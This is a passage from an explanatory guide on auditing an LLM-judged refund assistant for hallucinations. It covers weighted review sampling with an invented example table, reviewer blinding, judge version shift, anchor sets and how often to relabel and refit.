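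The remedy is to give every output some chance of review, as Gao and colleagues' method does. The evaluator could review all 396 flagged answers, a quarter of the low-risk band and one in 20 of the very-low-risk band, which adds about 141 reviews. Each hallucination found then counts as 1 divided by its answer's probability of review:

| Band (invented results) | Chance of review | Found | Each counts as | Estimated total |
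|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 | 232 | 1 | 232 |
| Low risk | 1/4 | 9 | 4 | 36 |
| Very low risk | 1/20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The estimated total is 288 of 1,800 outputs, or 16%. The evaluator can use the same weights when refitting the regression. The estimate is sensitive to the single hallucination found in the lowest band. Finding a second would raise it to 17.1%, and finding none would lower it to 14.9%. Sampling that band more heavily would reduce this sensitivity.

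A plain random audit is simpler but contains few misses. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which 13% of items have some property and an AI labeller misses 55% of those, so a random sample of 250 contains about 18 misses. The refund assistant's flag misses far fewer, so 100 random unflagged answers would contain about four hallucinations.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a large system of this kind at Pinterest. Every day it samples posts with probability proportional to:

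$$\text{views} \times (\text{risk score} + \varepsilon)$$

The small constant *ε* lets even posts with the lowest risk scores enter the sample. The risk score affects which posts the system picks but not their labels, so an outdated score tends to make the estimate less precise without biasing it. A language model labels the posts, and Dobi and colleagues estimate its error rates on smaller samples drawn with the same probabilities. They also warn against making selection depend too heavily on risk, because a few low-risk posts with very large weights can then dominate the estimate.

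Reviewers shouldn't know which answers are flagged and which are audits, or they may expect errors in the first group and skim the second. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) also recommends hiding the judge's verdict from the first reviewer and having senior labellers audit some decisions on disputed cases.

### When to relabel and refit

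Evaluators need fresh human labels when the assistant's model or prompt changes, even if the change is an improvement. Rajput and colleagues found that the same checker accepted 12% of wrong answers from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 55% from one with 14 billion parameters. Stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones can be harder to spot. A flag tuned on the old assistant may therefore miss a larger share of the new one's hallucinations.

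A new judge version needs less work. The human labels on stored answers are still valid, so the evaluator can run the new judge on those answers and refit the weights and threshold without new labels. Keeping the old weights and threshold is risky. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scored proposals and selected the top 30%. The selection changed by 59%, and the new judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. A new threshold can't separate proposals with the same score, so the evaluator would have to change the judge's prompt or drop the judge from the combination.

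A judge's agreement with people can also fall when neither model has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that this can happen because users ask different things or a company changes its policies. If the refund period changed from 14 days to 21, the evaluator would need to store the old policy with the old labels, or correct answers from last year would look like hallucinations.

A fixed set of answers with permanent human labels, which *Who Drifted* (2026) calls an anchor set, helps to find the cause when scores shift unexpectedly. The evaluator regularly reruns the judge on this set. If the judge's scores on the set change, the judge has changed. If they stay the same while scores on new answers change, the cause is more likely to be the assistant or its users.

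An anchor set can't reveal new kinds of error, so evaluators also need regular labels on recent outputs. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a weekly sample of about 300 texts, including some the judge accepted, some it sent for revision and some it rejected. The team retunes the judge if its agreement with the majority label falls outside the range for individual human raters. This standard is sensible because texts that are hard to label lower the raters' agreement too.

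Small audits detect changes slowly. Suppose the refund evaluator checks 100 unflagged answers a month, expects about four hallucinations and investigates if there are eight or more. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4% of months, but if the share of hallucinations among unflagged answers doubled, the count would reach eight in a given month only about half the time. After a known change to the assistant, its prompts or its documents, the evaluator should therefore label a new random sample immediately rather than wait for a monthly audit to reach that threshold.
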